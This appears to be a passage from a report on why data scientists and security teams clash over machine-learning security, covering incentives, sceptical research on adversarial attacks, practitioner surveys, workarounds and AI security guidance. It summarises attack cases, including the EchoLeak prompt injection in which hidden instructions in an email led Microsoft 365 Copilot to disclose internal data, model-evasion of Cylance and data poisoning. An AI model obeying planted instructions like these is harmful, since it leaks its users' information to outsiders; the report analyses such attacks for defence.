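Pay and deadlines are only part of what rewards a data scientist. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied data work, another kind of work that people considered important and neglected. In 2020 they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, working in fields such as health, farming and credit. The title quotes one of the participants in India.

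Building models brought these practitioners prestige and led to publications, which helped them compete for jobs. Collecting and cleaning data took a lot of time, and managers found it hard to track or reward. Clients expected "magic" from AI and were reluctant to pay for good data, so some practitioners focused on improving a model's score for a demonstration.

Pay had a similar effect on the people who collected the data. One start-up founder described a community health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the records were good. The worker collected the data carefully at first but lost motivation when the pay did not rise.

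The practitioners knew that data quality mattered, yet 92% had experienced at least one case in which bad data caused a chain of problems later in a project. The incentive view would predict this, but their training had also neglected data work. Sambasivan and colleagues can't show how much of the neglect of data quality came from poor rewards and how much from a lack of skill. The interviews are also six years old. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites them on undervalued data work, but it examines how practitioners define, assess and trust data quality, not whether data work has gained prestige.

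Defending a company's model, like cleaning its data, can take weeks, and the best result is that nothing goes wrong. Prestige in machine learning security goes mainly to researchers who publish a new attack or defence. An engineer who applies a known defence to a bank's fraud model has nothing new to publish, and may have to explain to a manager why the model's accuracy fell.

Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that organisations count data collection, documentation and repairs when deciding on promotions. The bank could do the same for security work. It could also reserve time in each project for attack tests, as Mink and colleagues suggest.

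### Pressure to deploy quickly

In an opinion piece from August 2026, Taylor writes that his teams at Entrata went in eighteen months from discussing whether to use AI to "debating how fast we can deploy it". The technology side wants access and speed while the security side wants control, and he thinks both instincts are correct. Taylor is both the company's chief technology officer and its CISO, so he has to answer for late projects as well as security failures. Few companies could give one person both jobs, but companies could still make both teams answer for the same results.

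NetSPI, which sells security tests, claims that data science teams are keeping many security teams "at an arm’s length" in the rush to release generative AI, and that fear of missing out drives many of the projects. NetSPI gains if readers believe this, and it does not say how many companies it is describing.

The independent surveys by the World Economic Forum and ISACA give only indirect evidence of pressure, because they measured security checks and the involvement of security staff. Both became more common, so the rush to deploy has not stopped companies from adding checks. But some organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey assessed their tools only once. A single check fits a tight schedule better than repeated checks, though these companies may have had other reasons for not repeating it.

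### Whether poor security also causes delays

Security managers can reply that skipping security doesn't save time, because an attack or a flaw found late will hold up the project anyway. If so, data scientists who care only about delivery dates should want early tests.

The direct evidence for this is weak. NetSPI claims that many organisations could have avoided "a lot of pain" by testing earlier, but it doesn't give the number of projects or the length of the delays. Taylor has seen technical teams use AI to write software without a reliable way to check the results. He says they may feel faster while creating more review and rework for later. His point is mainly about faulty output, and he offers no measurements either.

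Sambasivan and colleagues provide better evidence, although it concerns neglected data. One medical robotics team lost four months of data because some of the documentation was missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. Other teams had to collect their data again or abandon their projects. Early steps could often have prevented these problems, and the same may well be true of security flaws.

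The comparison has a limit, however. Bad data tends to cause trouble eventually because the model handles ordinary cases every day. A weakness to attack causes no delay unless an attacker exploits it or a tester finds it, which may never happen. A team that skips the attack test will therefore often finish earlier and suffer no consequences.

Some of the data problems also took two or three years to appear, and by then the people who had saved the time could have moved to other work. If the bank required an attack test before launch and counted any late repairs against the project's own schedule, even data scientists who cared only about the release date would have a reason to look for weaknesses early.

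## The view that data scientists are right to doubt the threat

Some data scientists know about attacks on models and have time to defend against them, but choose not to because they think nobody will attack theirs. Several researchers, including some at security companies, largely agree with them. These researchers accept that the attacks work in the laboratory, but argue that real attackers have easier ways to get what they want, and that companies can often stop the remaining attacks without changing the model.

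### How attackers get past models in use

Many published attacks rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's error would rise or fall if each part of an input changed slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model can use the gradient to find the small change most likely to make the model fail. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) doubted that criminals go to this trouble. They cited a 2020 prediction by the consultancy Gartner that, by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. When they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

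They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, the fake websites that collect people's passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to sort. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades, with no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

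However, this sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A strong adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so the company's experts might never have seen one. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

Their description of Facebook's spam filter gives a more practical reason to doubt the threat. Each of the filter's four layers mixes machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block large-scale attacks, such as floods of trial messages, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Spammers get no immediate answer from the filter, so they can't easily tell which of their changes helped. Many laboratory attacks, by contrast, assume a single model that answers every query.

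Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest, competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none of those figures included people's effort.

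Security companies make the same calculation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked "Why prioritize this one?" in a 2022 discussion, pointing out that plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or send it queries, and they can't change one feature of the traffic without affecting others. But its authors also consider simple, blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack, because these require no knowledge of the model. Phishers also gave the detector trouble with little effort, so the evidence supports doubts about sophisticated attacks much better than it supports the belief that nobody tries to fool models.

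### When a robust model is worth its cost

A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily fool, usually because its developers used adversarial training or a similar defence. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) worked out when a company should pay for a robust model.

Here, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equation, the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, so it gets an extra p × (A − z) of all inputs right when attacked, but an extra (1 − p) × z wrong when nobody is attacking. If all errors are equally harmful, the gain and the loss are equal when z = p × A. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces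 attacks in 1% of its inputs, that is a loss of 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model with an accuracy below 94.05% would do more harm than good.

Errors rarely cost the same, though. A bank that lends to an honest customer by mistake may get its money back, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. Raff and colleagues allow for this with a general formula, but they left out a z when they simplified it and repeated the omission in the version they published in 2025. The corrected formula gives the following results for a model that is 95% accurate.

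| Share of inputs that are attacks | Largest acceptable loss if an attack costs as much as an ordinary error | If it costs 10 times as much | If it costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |

Bunzel's average loss on small photographs was 7.6 points. A model with that loss would not be worth using in three of these six cases, would be narrowly worth using in two, and would clearly be worth using in one. A data scientist and a security manager could therefore agree on every technical point and still reach opposite conclusions if they guessed differently about how often attacks happen and how much they cost.

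The calculation also favors robust models, since even the top model in RobustBench's ranking did far worse under attack than on ordinary images. The table leaves out the cost of training too. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and a company that retrains every quarter pays for it each time.

The researchers conclude that most companies should concentrate on accuracy. They consider evasion by an outsider with limited knowledge realistic, but not poisoning, and they think companies can deal with most theft of data by other means. They consider attacks that need complete knowledge of the model impractical because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. These ratings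 are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not measure how often any of the attacks occur.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, companies whose models go into other firms' products, and organisations that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks. They recommend that these groups consider robust models. Robust models also become more useful after someone has stolen a company's model or data, or when customers receive a copy they can take apart. For example, researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, extracted the signs that its model associated with harmless programs, and added them to malicious files, which the product then accepted.

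So the best-developed argument against robust models leaves open whether the bank in this report's example needs one. Raff and colleagues would have the bank list its models and the plausible attacks on each, then make only the riskiest models robust. They also expect that if companies improve their ordinary security and neglect their models, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

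### Cheaper protection outside the model

Raff and colleagues propose several measures that don't change the model. To guard against poisoning, a company can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and staff can restore an earlier copy. This doesn't help if the example was already false when the company signed it, so the company still needs to know where its data came from.

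A company can defend against evasion by making customers register with a credit card before they use the model, or by adding human-written rules that an attacker would also have to get round. It can also retrain the model regularly, so that an attack prepared against the old version may fail against the new one. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that some of these steps inconvenience customers or create work for the data scientists, but managers can judge their effects more easily than those of a robust model.

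To test this advice, Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as practical or real attacks. Several were academic experiments or flaws that researchers had reported to the affected company. Only one was plainly a crime against a system in use. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government facial recognition check, then submitted false invoices worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of this fraud, and that a more robust face model might not have been needed.

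A broader collection of incidents also supports ordinary precautions. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, by Grosse and colleagues, combines earlier and new reports into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow established good practice in security and privacy. The researchers suggest that access control may help somewhat against direct attacks on AI, but they found little research on good practice for such attacks. With only 32 incidents, the database is more useful for studying causes than for estimating how often attacks happen.

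### What practitioners have experienced

Surveys can reveal incidents that companies never made public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 24 of the 139 practitioners, or 17.3%, said that someone or something had circumvented an AI system or workflow at their organisation. When the researchers asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, and four described familiar attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little information to classify the incident.

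Even the five reports of attacks are uncertain. Three described evasion, but two of those involved recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the two poisoning reports was much more specific. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. They could damage the model without gradient-based methods, and a firewall would not have kept them out.

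The participants mostly worried about problems other than attacks on machine learning. The researchers asked about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning particular attacks, and counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of other security problems, and 52 of problems with data, such as leaks and difficulty sharing it safely. Only 17.2% thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

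People who dismissed an attack often gave a reason specific to their own system. Fourteen said outsiders could not reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to poison it. One explained that the data came from clinical studies the organisation ran itself. A threat model should contain such answers. Other answers were less convincing. For example, five people dismissed evasion by talking about their training data, although evasion happens after training.

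Organisations had more protective measures if they had already experienced a circumvention or if the survey participant expected an attack. This fits the sceptics' view that companies spend money where they see danger. It could also mean that better-protected organisations notice more attacks, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. Organisations also had more measures if their AI use was more advanced or if the participant reported knowing about adversarial machine learning, so knowledge may matter as well. The measures included documentation and incident response plans, and the researchers didn't check how well any of them worked.

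### How many models an outsider can reach

Whether an attack is possible depends largely on access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see or change in one of their AI projects. About a third said outsiders could submit queries and see the results. A quarter said outsiders had no access to the data, the model, its inputs or its outputs, and another quarter left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered.

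The sceptics are right that many published attacks assume too much. Only 4.1% of the practitioners reported the access needed for an evasion attack that requires inspecting the model. Most published evasion attacks that rely only on queries needed between 100 and 1,000 of them, but only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

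That last comparison understates how practical the attacks are. A system with no query limit also accepts 1,000 queries, and about 29% of the practitioners reported systems that would accept at least 100. Altogether, 34.6% reported systems that give an attacker the basic access needed to evade the model without seeing inside it.

Training data is harder to reach directly, and only 6.6% of the practitioners said outsiders could access theirs. However, among those who kept it closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might have planted false examples before the company collected it. Almost half of all the practitioners also adapted models made by someone else, which may already contain a backdoor. A data scientist may therefore be right that outsiders can't access the company's database but overlook these earlier opportunities for attack.

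These figures measure the opportunity to attack, and most people who could query a model presumably had no wish to attack it. A data science team can still use the figures to check one of its own arguments. If its model is among the quarter that outsiders can't reach in any way, the team has a good reason to put other work first.

### Why language models weaken the sceptics' case

Most of this evidence concerns models that classify images, payments or web pages. Language models are also open to prompt injection, which an attacker can carry out in ordinary language.

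In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's e-mail and documents. An outsider could send an employee a message with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that message while answering the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and disclose internal information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

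EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it is little evidence of how often criminals use prompt injection. But it undermines two of the sceptics' reasons for doubt. The attacker didn't need inside access, because an AI office assistant has to read messages from strangers. The attack also didn't depend on tiny changes to an image, which might stop working on a different camera or model. AI agents, which can send messages or change files themselves, could do even more damage.

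The older studies were not designed to find attacks like this. Raff and colleagues excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and a person can write a prompt injection by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues searched for adversarial examples and gradients. The later survey by Grosse and colleagues ended in July 2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The risk estimates from these studies can't be applied to an assistant that reads a company's mail.

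The sceptics' reasoning about costs carries over much better. If attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, they should be interested in one that requires only a well-written e-mail. And if protection outside the model is often better value, a company can limit which documents an assistant may read, stop it from sending information to unknown addresses and require a person to approve risky actions, all without retraining the model.

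### What a low number of incidents can mean

An attack enters the statistics only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose attackers fool the models of 100 companies in a year, ten of the companies notice and two report it publicly. A database would show two incidents. If better monitoring let 50 companies notice and the same share of them reported it, the database would show ten, although the number of attacks had stayed the same.

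None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a model for attacks. If that is even roughly typical, the small number of known incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common either. Data scientists can reasonably object when a security team treats missing reports as proof of hidden attacks, because that makes the threat impossible to disprove.

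Some attacks are easier to miss than others. If criminals evade a bank's fraud model, customers eventually dispute the payments and the bank sees a loss, even if it can't tell whether the criminals manipulated the model or were just lucky. Someone who copies the model through ordinary queries, or discovers whose records it was trained on, may cause no loss that would prompt an investigation. A low number of reports is therefore somewhat reassuring about costly fraud, but very weak evidence that copying is rare.

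Raff and colleagues suggest that companies replace some of this guesswork by having people carefully check a random sample of predictions, which gives an upper limit on the share that are attacks. If the bank checks 3,000 random payments and finds no attack, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up no more than 0.1% of all payments. At that rate, shown in the top row of the earlier table, a robust model with an average loss of accuracy is worth using only if an attack costs close to 100 times as much as an ordinary error. The check works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack, and it could easily miss a single attempt to steal a very large sum.

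### What would persuade a sceptical data scientist

Sceptical data scientists already accept that models are vulnerable, so a security manager who tells them this adds nothing new. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), who studied phishing detectors, argue that practitioners need evidence of how an attack affects the people who use the system, since a page that fools the model may not fool its visitors. The manager therefore has to describe a particular attacker, how they would reach the model and what loss they would cause, and then ask for a security measure proportionate to that threat.

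Suppose the bank sells its fraud model as a service, and a criminal group controls one of the client firms. The group could use the client's account to submit invented payments, see which ones the model flags and adjust the rest. Security staff could try the same attack with a test account and the same number of queries a client gets. If they found a pattern that the model missed, the bank's fraud analysts could estimate how much money criminals might take before anyone noticed.

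The first request to the data scientists should then be small, such as help setting a query limit and deciding which patterns should raise an alert. If the security staff could still get fraudulent payments through, they would have a reason to discuss adversarial training, along with figures to weigh against the lost accuracy. If a serious attempt failed, the data scientists would have some evidence for their doubts.

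The same bank might have a model that predicts how much cash its ATMs will need, trained on the bank's own records and closed to outsiders. The security team would struggle to name anyone who would gain by fooling the model, or a way to fool it without first breaking into the bank's systems. A data scientist who declines to build a defence into this model is probably right, and restricting who can change the records should be enough.

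## The view that security teams provoke the resistance

Even a small, well-chosen request can fail if the data scientists are already tired of the security team. Some researchers blame much of the rule-breaking in offices on the rules themselves, and on security teams that write them without watching how people work. They argue that staff resist security that arrives late, takes effort and gets in the way of the job, and that each bad experience makes staff less willing to listen the next time.

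Most of the evidence comes from office staff dealing with passwords, memory sticks and shared files, so applying it to data scientists takes some guesswork. Angela Sasse, a computer scientist who has worked at University College London and Ruhr University Bochum, co-wrote most of the main studies, so the studies are not fully independent of each other.

### How small demands add up

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they expected compliance to have for themselves and for the organisation. The researchers described employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget that managers can spend well or waste.

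CyBOK's *Human Factors*, a chapter that Sasse co-wrote for a reference work on cybersecurity, explains the reasoning. Employees have production tasks, such as preparing a quotation for a customer, which they regard as their job. They also have enabling tasks, which protect the organisation in the long run but produce nothing. Security is one of these, along with safety and diversity training. People have a rough sense of how much time and effort it is reasonable to spend on enabling tasks. As these tasks use up that allowance over a day, people become more likely to bypass the next one.

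The time and effort a single task takes can also change suddenly. Typing a familiar password takes an employee a few seconds. If she has forgotten it after a holiday, she may wait 20 minutes for the help desk and then have to invent and memorise a new one while the customer waits for the quotation.

In the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse counts not only effort as part of the burden of a security measure, but also the time people lose when it makes their main task fail, delays it or forces them to start again. She adds that the burden people perceive matters more than what an observer could measure. A two-minute form that interrupts difficult work might therefore reduce goodwill more than a ten-minute form at a convenient moment.

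So a refusal may have little to do with the request itself. For example, a data scientist at the bank might put up with three hours of enabling tasks a week, when existing rules already take two and a half. If the security team then asked for an hour's help with a threat model, the total would rise to three and a half hours, and the data scientist would put it off. The same person would have agreed in a week with only one hour of other demands. The security manager might conclude that the data scientist won't think about attackers, although the quickest remedy might be to abolish a form that the existing rules require.

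The idea is plausible but hard to test. Nobody in these studies measured anyone's budget, and 17 interviews can't establish that a fixed limit exists. Any refusal can also be explained afterwards by saying that the budget had run out. A company could test the idea better by removing one burden from a random half of its teams and seeing whether those teams agreed more often to an unrelated security request.

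According to CyBOK, Beautement and colleagues advise security specialists to talk openly with line managers about how much time staff have for enabling tasks, and how much of that time can go to security. They can then decide which demands matter most for the risks a particular group faces. CyBOK also suggests timing a new security task before introducing it, which few security teams would find difficult.

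### Data, packages and computing power

A data scientist who joins the bank's fraud project needs payment records, packages and computing power. Packages are ready-made code that other people publish, and computing power usually means servers rented from a cloud company. The security team has good reasons to control all three, because the records are confidential, a package can contain malicious code, and a badly configured server can expose data to the internet.

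For data scientists, though, these controls may mean submitting a series of applications and waiting for answers before they can start modelling. If the security team then asks for an attack test shortly before launch, the data scientists will probably have run out of patience, even though this is the security team's most useful request.

Approval processes also suit this work badly because data scientists experiment. An accountant may use the same three programs for years after a single approval, but a data scientist might try ten packages in a month and keep one. If each package needs its own approval, nine of the ten requests are for packages that get dropped, and a data scientist whose manager counts experiments will notice every request.

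However, security rules do not cause all of these delays. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed data scientists at a large financial organisation who had great trouble getting data because it was spread across many systems with different owners, whose designers had not planned for analysis. Removing a security check would not have solved this. But a tired data scientist may not care which department caused the delay, and could be just as irritated by the next security request.

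### Workarounds by people who care about security

Security-conscious employees who think they can't follow the official policy sometimes invent their own measures instead. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) call this "shadow security" in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, an analysis of interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. The security team and senior managers usually don't see these measures.

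One employee, for example, had no encrypted memory stick, so he moved files on an ordinary one. He knew this was against the policy and deleted the files afterwards to reduce the risk. Other workarounds were more common.

| Problem | What employees did | Participants who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures blocked a task | Used methods outside the rules, such as changing a file's extension to get it past a filter | 43 |
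| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down | 37 |
| Access to a system took too long to set up | Used a colleague's account | 13 |
| The connection to the company network was slow or unreliable | Kept working copies of files on their own laptops | 12 |

One new team member waited about four months for access and got it when he was about to leave. Another employee carried two company laptops because he could install software on only one. Kirlappos and colleagues do not mention data science among the departments in the study, which ranged from customer service to IT, but a data scientist might similarly carry a second laptop to try out packages, or copy payment records to a laptop because the approved server is slow.

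All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. More awareness training would therefore have achieved little with most of them. Kirlappos and colleagues think it could even do harm, because people who already find the rules a burden see training as more time wasted on security.

The workarounds were unsafe even though employees meant well. Deleting a file from a memory stick often leaves data that someone can recover. If two people share an account, the company can't tell from its records which of them opened a file. Employees who take such precautions may believe they have dealt with the risk and so see no reason to ask for help.

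Line managers often decided what happened in practice. Fifty-seven participants said they learned about security through discussions with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers controlled access to data. Yet the three managers who discussed security training had received none. If the bank works in the same way, a new data scientist will learn the rules, and which of them people ignore, from the head of the data science team.

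Employees also had little success in changing the rules. One had complained that a contractor received a laptop with a director's files still on it, and felt that nobody listened. Eight participants said their concerns went unnoticed. If employees then stop complaining, the security team could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

The study has some evidence that easier security works better. Nineteen participants said they behaved securely because it took little effort or came with another part of the job. For example, in a new wing where nobody had a fixed desk, people had to clear away their papers every evening. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend that security teams use workarounds to learn where the rules fail, and design replacements with the people who have to use them.

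These numbers don't show how common workarounds are in other companies. The participants answered an invitation in a company newsletter, with encouragement from the CISO, and each received about $40. People with a grievance about security may have been more likely to take part, while those with the worst habits may have stayed away. The researchers also didn't ask everyone directly about breaking rules, so some participants probably had workarounds they never mentioned.

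A more serious problem is that people who have broken a rule have a reason to blame it. Participants often knew that their behaviour was insecure but said they had no choice. Some of their explanations must be true, since nobody can work for four months without access to the necessary systems. Others may exaggerate a minor inconvenience, and we can't tell from the interviews which are which. *Comply or die is dead* also found, in interviews with 126 employees, that people saw security as conflicting with productive work. Kirlappos and colleagues had analysed their own interviews in an earlier paper, so the two studies may overlap.

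### How far security chiefs are to blame

For their 2013 paper *CISOs and Organisational Culture: Their Own Worst Enemy?*, Ashenden and Sasse interviewed five CISOs in depth. They concluded that the CISOs struggled for credibility because people saw them as having little power, they were confused about their role, and they could not engage effectively with employees.

Only the last of these is clearly the CISO's own failing, and even that may reflect a lack of time or staff. A CISO can do little about a lack of power if the chief executive won't grant it. Confusion about the role could also come from the organisation, as companies still disagree about which executive should be responsible for AI. Five interviews can suggest how a CISO loses standing, but not how often it happens or which cause matters most.

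Security managers accused of arriving late can also reply that they can't review a project early if nobody tells them it exists. As ISACA's surveys showed, companies often leave security staff out of AI projects. Data scientists who have had a bad review may leave the security team out of their next project, which makes that review late too. Both teams then have experience to support their low opinion of each other, whichever team started it.

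Strict rules can make sense from the security manager's position. Many security teams are short of staff, and applying one rule to everybody takes less work than deciding project by project. The security manager may also have to explain an exception after a breach, when the data scientist who asked for it may have moved to another project. Punishment is rarely practical either, because, as Kirlappos and colleagues point out, if most employees break some rule, a company would have too many to discipline. A manager with few staff and no credible sanctions may see little alternative to blocking things.

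Some chief information security officers (CISOs) want to change how they deal with employees. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) held five workshops over eight months with 30 members of a Swiss CISO community on human-centred security, the practice of designing security around the people who have to carry it out. CISOs who give that much time to the subject are probably more interested in it than most, but it would still be unfair to assume that CISOs in general don't care about the burden they impose.

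### When security analysts are the reluctant ones

Security staff can also be the ones who resist data scientists' work. The data scientists Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed worked inside the financial organisation's cybersecurity department, which had several hundred employees. They built models for its security analysts, for example to pick out dangerous alerts from large numbers of them. An informal poll suggested that the analysts made little use of the AI tools they had. To find out why, the researchers interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders.

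Several of the analysts' complaints could have come from a data scientist talking about a security review. One analyst heard about a model only when it was ready. Nobody had explained its purpose, and the data scientists had not checked their ideas with the analysts while developing it. Another said that some models had created "a lot of additional work for us" and that the data scientists had abandoned one such effort after years. A data scientist admitted that the analysts had lost confidence in the team after an unnecessary and poorly performing model, and that the next one would have to be really good to win it back.

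The analysts did not say this openly. The department held regular meetings to collect feedback on the models, but analysts rarely spoke up and were more honest in casual conversation. One data scientist thought the analysts were afraid to admit they weren't using all the models. A security manager who hears no objections at a project meeting should therefore be slow to conclude that the data scientists agree.

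The case makes it less likely that data scientists resist because of something specific to their profession. Security analysts were also reluctant when another team came to them late with something that added to their work. Many interviewees were enthusiastic about what AI could do for them, so supporting an idea in general was not enough to make people use a particular tool.

Other explanations also fit the case, including a lack of knowledge on both sides. Some analysts found the models' output hard to understand and treated it like "magic", and the data scientists knew too little about security to choose useful goals. Analysts also feared that AI would take their jobs. A data scientist facing a security review may worry about a delay, but has no similar reason to fear that the review will replace them.

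Taking part in the work seemed to help. One analyst described a hackathon, where mixed teams build something in a short time, as a main step towards understanding machine learning. A data scientist said people were happier with a product when they had influenced it. The bank's security staff could try this by joining the fraud project while the data scientists are still choosing their data and changes are easy to make.

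The study covers a single organisation, and four of the six analysts already used machine learning tools or had helped to develop them, so they may have been friendlier to AI than their colleagues. Slavova and Zhauniarovich also drew a diagram that traces the low use of AI tools to seven root causes, but they acknowledge that its links are logical connections they did not test.

### Bans on generative AI

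A ban on a tool that people already use imposes more at once than most security measures. In 2023, Samsung barred employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after staff had entered internal source code into ChatGPT. The worry was reasonable, because code pasted into an outside service leaves the company's control. Critics argue that such bans produce shadow AI, where staff keep using the same tools on their own phones and accounts, out of the security team's sight.

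The Samsung case doesn't settle the argument, because the leak came before the ban. It shows why a company might want to restrict these tools, but not how employees respond to a ban.

The number of people who use unapproved tools doesn't show whether a ban has increased risk either, because a ban can raise that number while reducing total use. Suppose 300 employees use a public chatbot that their company allows. The company then bans it, and 100 of them continue in secret. Unapproved use has risen from zero to 100 people, and in a sense the ban caused all of it, because the same use was allowed before, but total use has fallen by two thirds. If the risk depends on the number of users, the company is worse off only if each secret user poses more than three times the risk of an open one. That could happen if people who hide their use also avoid asking which data they may enter.

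Comparing companies would raise a different problem. If firms with bans had more shadow AI than firms without them, the bans might have led people to hide their use, or managers might have imposed the bans because they had found many employees already using unapproved tools. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how many people used the tools before and after a ban, and how that number changed over the same period in similar companies without one. In a company with no rule at all, a ban can't be the cause, and people may use unapproved tools simply because nobody has told them which ones are approved.

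The interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues give the critics some indirect support. Forty-three of the 118 participants worked around security measures that blocked their work, and some people would probably do the same with a chatbot. But those employees often could not finish the task without a particular document or login. A data scientist who loses an AI assistant can usually still write the code, only more slowly, so more people might accept the loss. The researchers also think that strict technical controls can prevent workarounds, but that the resentment they cause makes people less cooperative later.

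A ban probably causes more evasion where the tool saves a lot of time and the company offers no alternative. The bank could approve one AI assistant for its data scientists and keep customer records out of it. CyBOK describes a "break the glass" policy for data access, which lets people without permission go ahead but flags what they have done. The bank could use the same approach for other AI tools. The security team would then learn which tools the data scientists want and could ask them why. A firm block is still sensible for uploads of payment records, because the bank can't retrieve them afterwards.

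## What published AI security guidance asks of data science teams

Since 2023, security agencies, standards bodies and legislators have published long lists of measures for protecting AI systems, which a company's security manager can draw on when deciding what to ask of data scientists. Most of these documents are addressed to an organisation, a "provider" or a "developer", so the company still has to decide which team does the work. The most precise measures concern files and data, which data scientists handle every day. The guidance on cooperation between teams is brief and leaves nearly everything to the company.

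### Threats, threat models and permission to speak up

NCSC and CISA list data scientists first among the people they urge to read *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The list also includes risk owners, the managers who decide whether the organisation accepts a risk. The agencies expect data scientists to keep up with relevant threats and the ways a model can fail, and to help risk owners make informed decisions. At the bank, a data scientist would explain how much a defence would reduce the fraud model's accuracy, and a senior manager would decide whether to accept that reduction.

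The agencies don't explain how data scientists should acquire this knowledge. They ask companies to train developers in secure coding and secure AI practices, but data scientists only have to "maintain an awareness". That may not be enough, since some of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed still misunderstood the attacks after hearing a definition and several examples.

The other measures cover a project from design to daily operation. The provider assesses the threats, including possible harm to users and society, and records its reasoning. It documents the data and the model, tests the system's security before release, and afterwards logs inputs and watches for changes in behaviour. NCSC and CISA list adversarial training as one of many considerations in choosing a model, along with the model's complexity and how easily people can interpret its answers. A data scientist can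 therefore weigh the threats, decide against adversarial training, and still be following the guidance.

NCSC and CISA acknowledge that secure design takes significant resources throughout a system's life. They say it will prevent costly redesigns later, but give no figures. Seventeen organisations contributed to the document, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several university centres. None was a bank, hospital or manufacturer, so it's unclear whether anyone checked that a small data science team in an ordinary company could follow all of the guidance.

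*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies, is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run an AI system somebody else developed. It doesn't apply to a company that only uses a chatbot on a supplier's servers.

The NSA wants these organisations to identify each person's role and how they are held accountable for it, especially if different people manage the AI system and the IT environment. The person accountable for AI cybersecurity should be the one accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity in general, which in most companies would be the CISO. This clearly answers a question that divided the practitioners in the interviews, but only at the senior level. A data scientist still wouldn't know from this guidance who will test a particular model.

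The organisation should also require the system's main developer to supply a threat model, which the staff who deploy the system use to plan their defences. If the bank sold its fraud model to smaller banks to run themselves, each could demand this document. The selling bank's data scientists would have to help write it, since they know where the training data came from and how the model reacts to unusual payments.

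NSA's only direct request about relations between the teams is for a "collaborative culture" in which data science, infrastructure and cybersecurity teams can voice concerns and the organisation addresses them. The aim is sound, but NSA doesn't describe a meeting, a deadline or a person who must reply. The security analysts Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed had regular feedback meetings but rarely spoke up in them, so a company could formally follow this advice and still not hear its teams' concerns.

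### Data and models from outside the company

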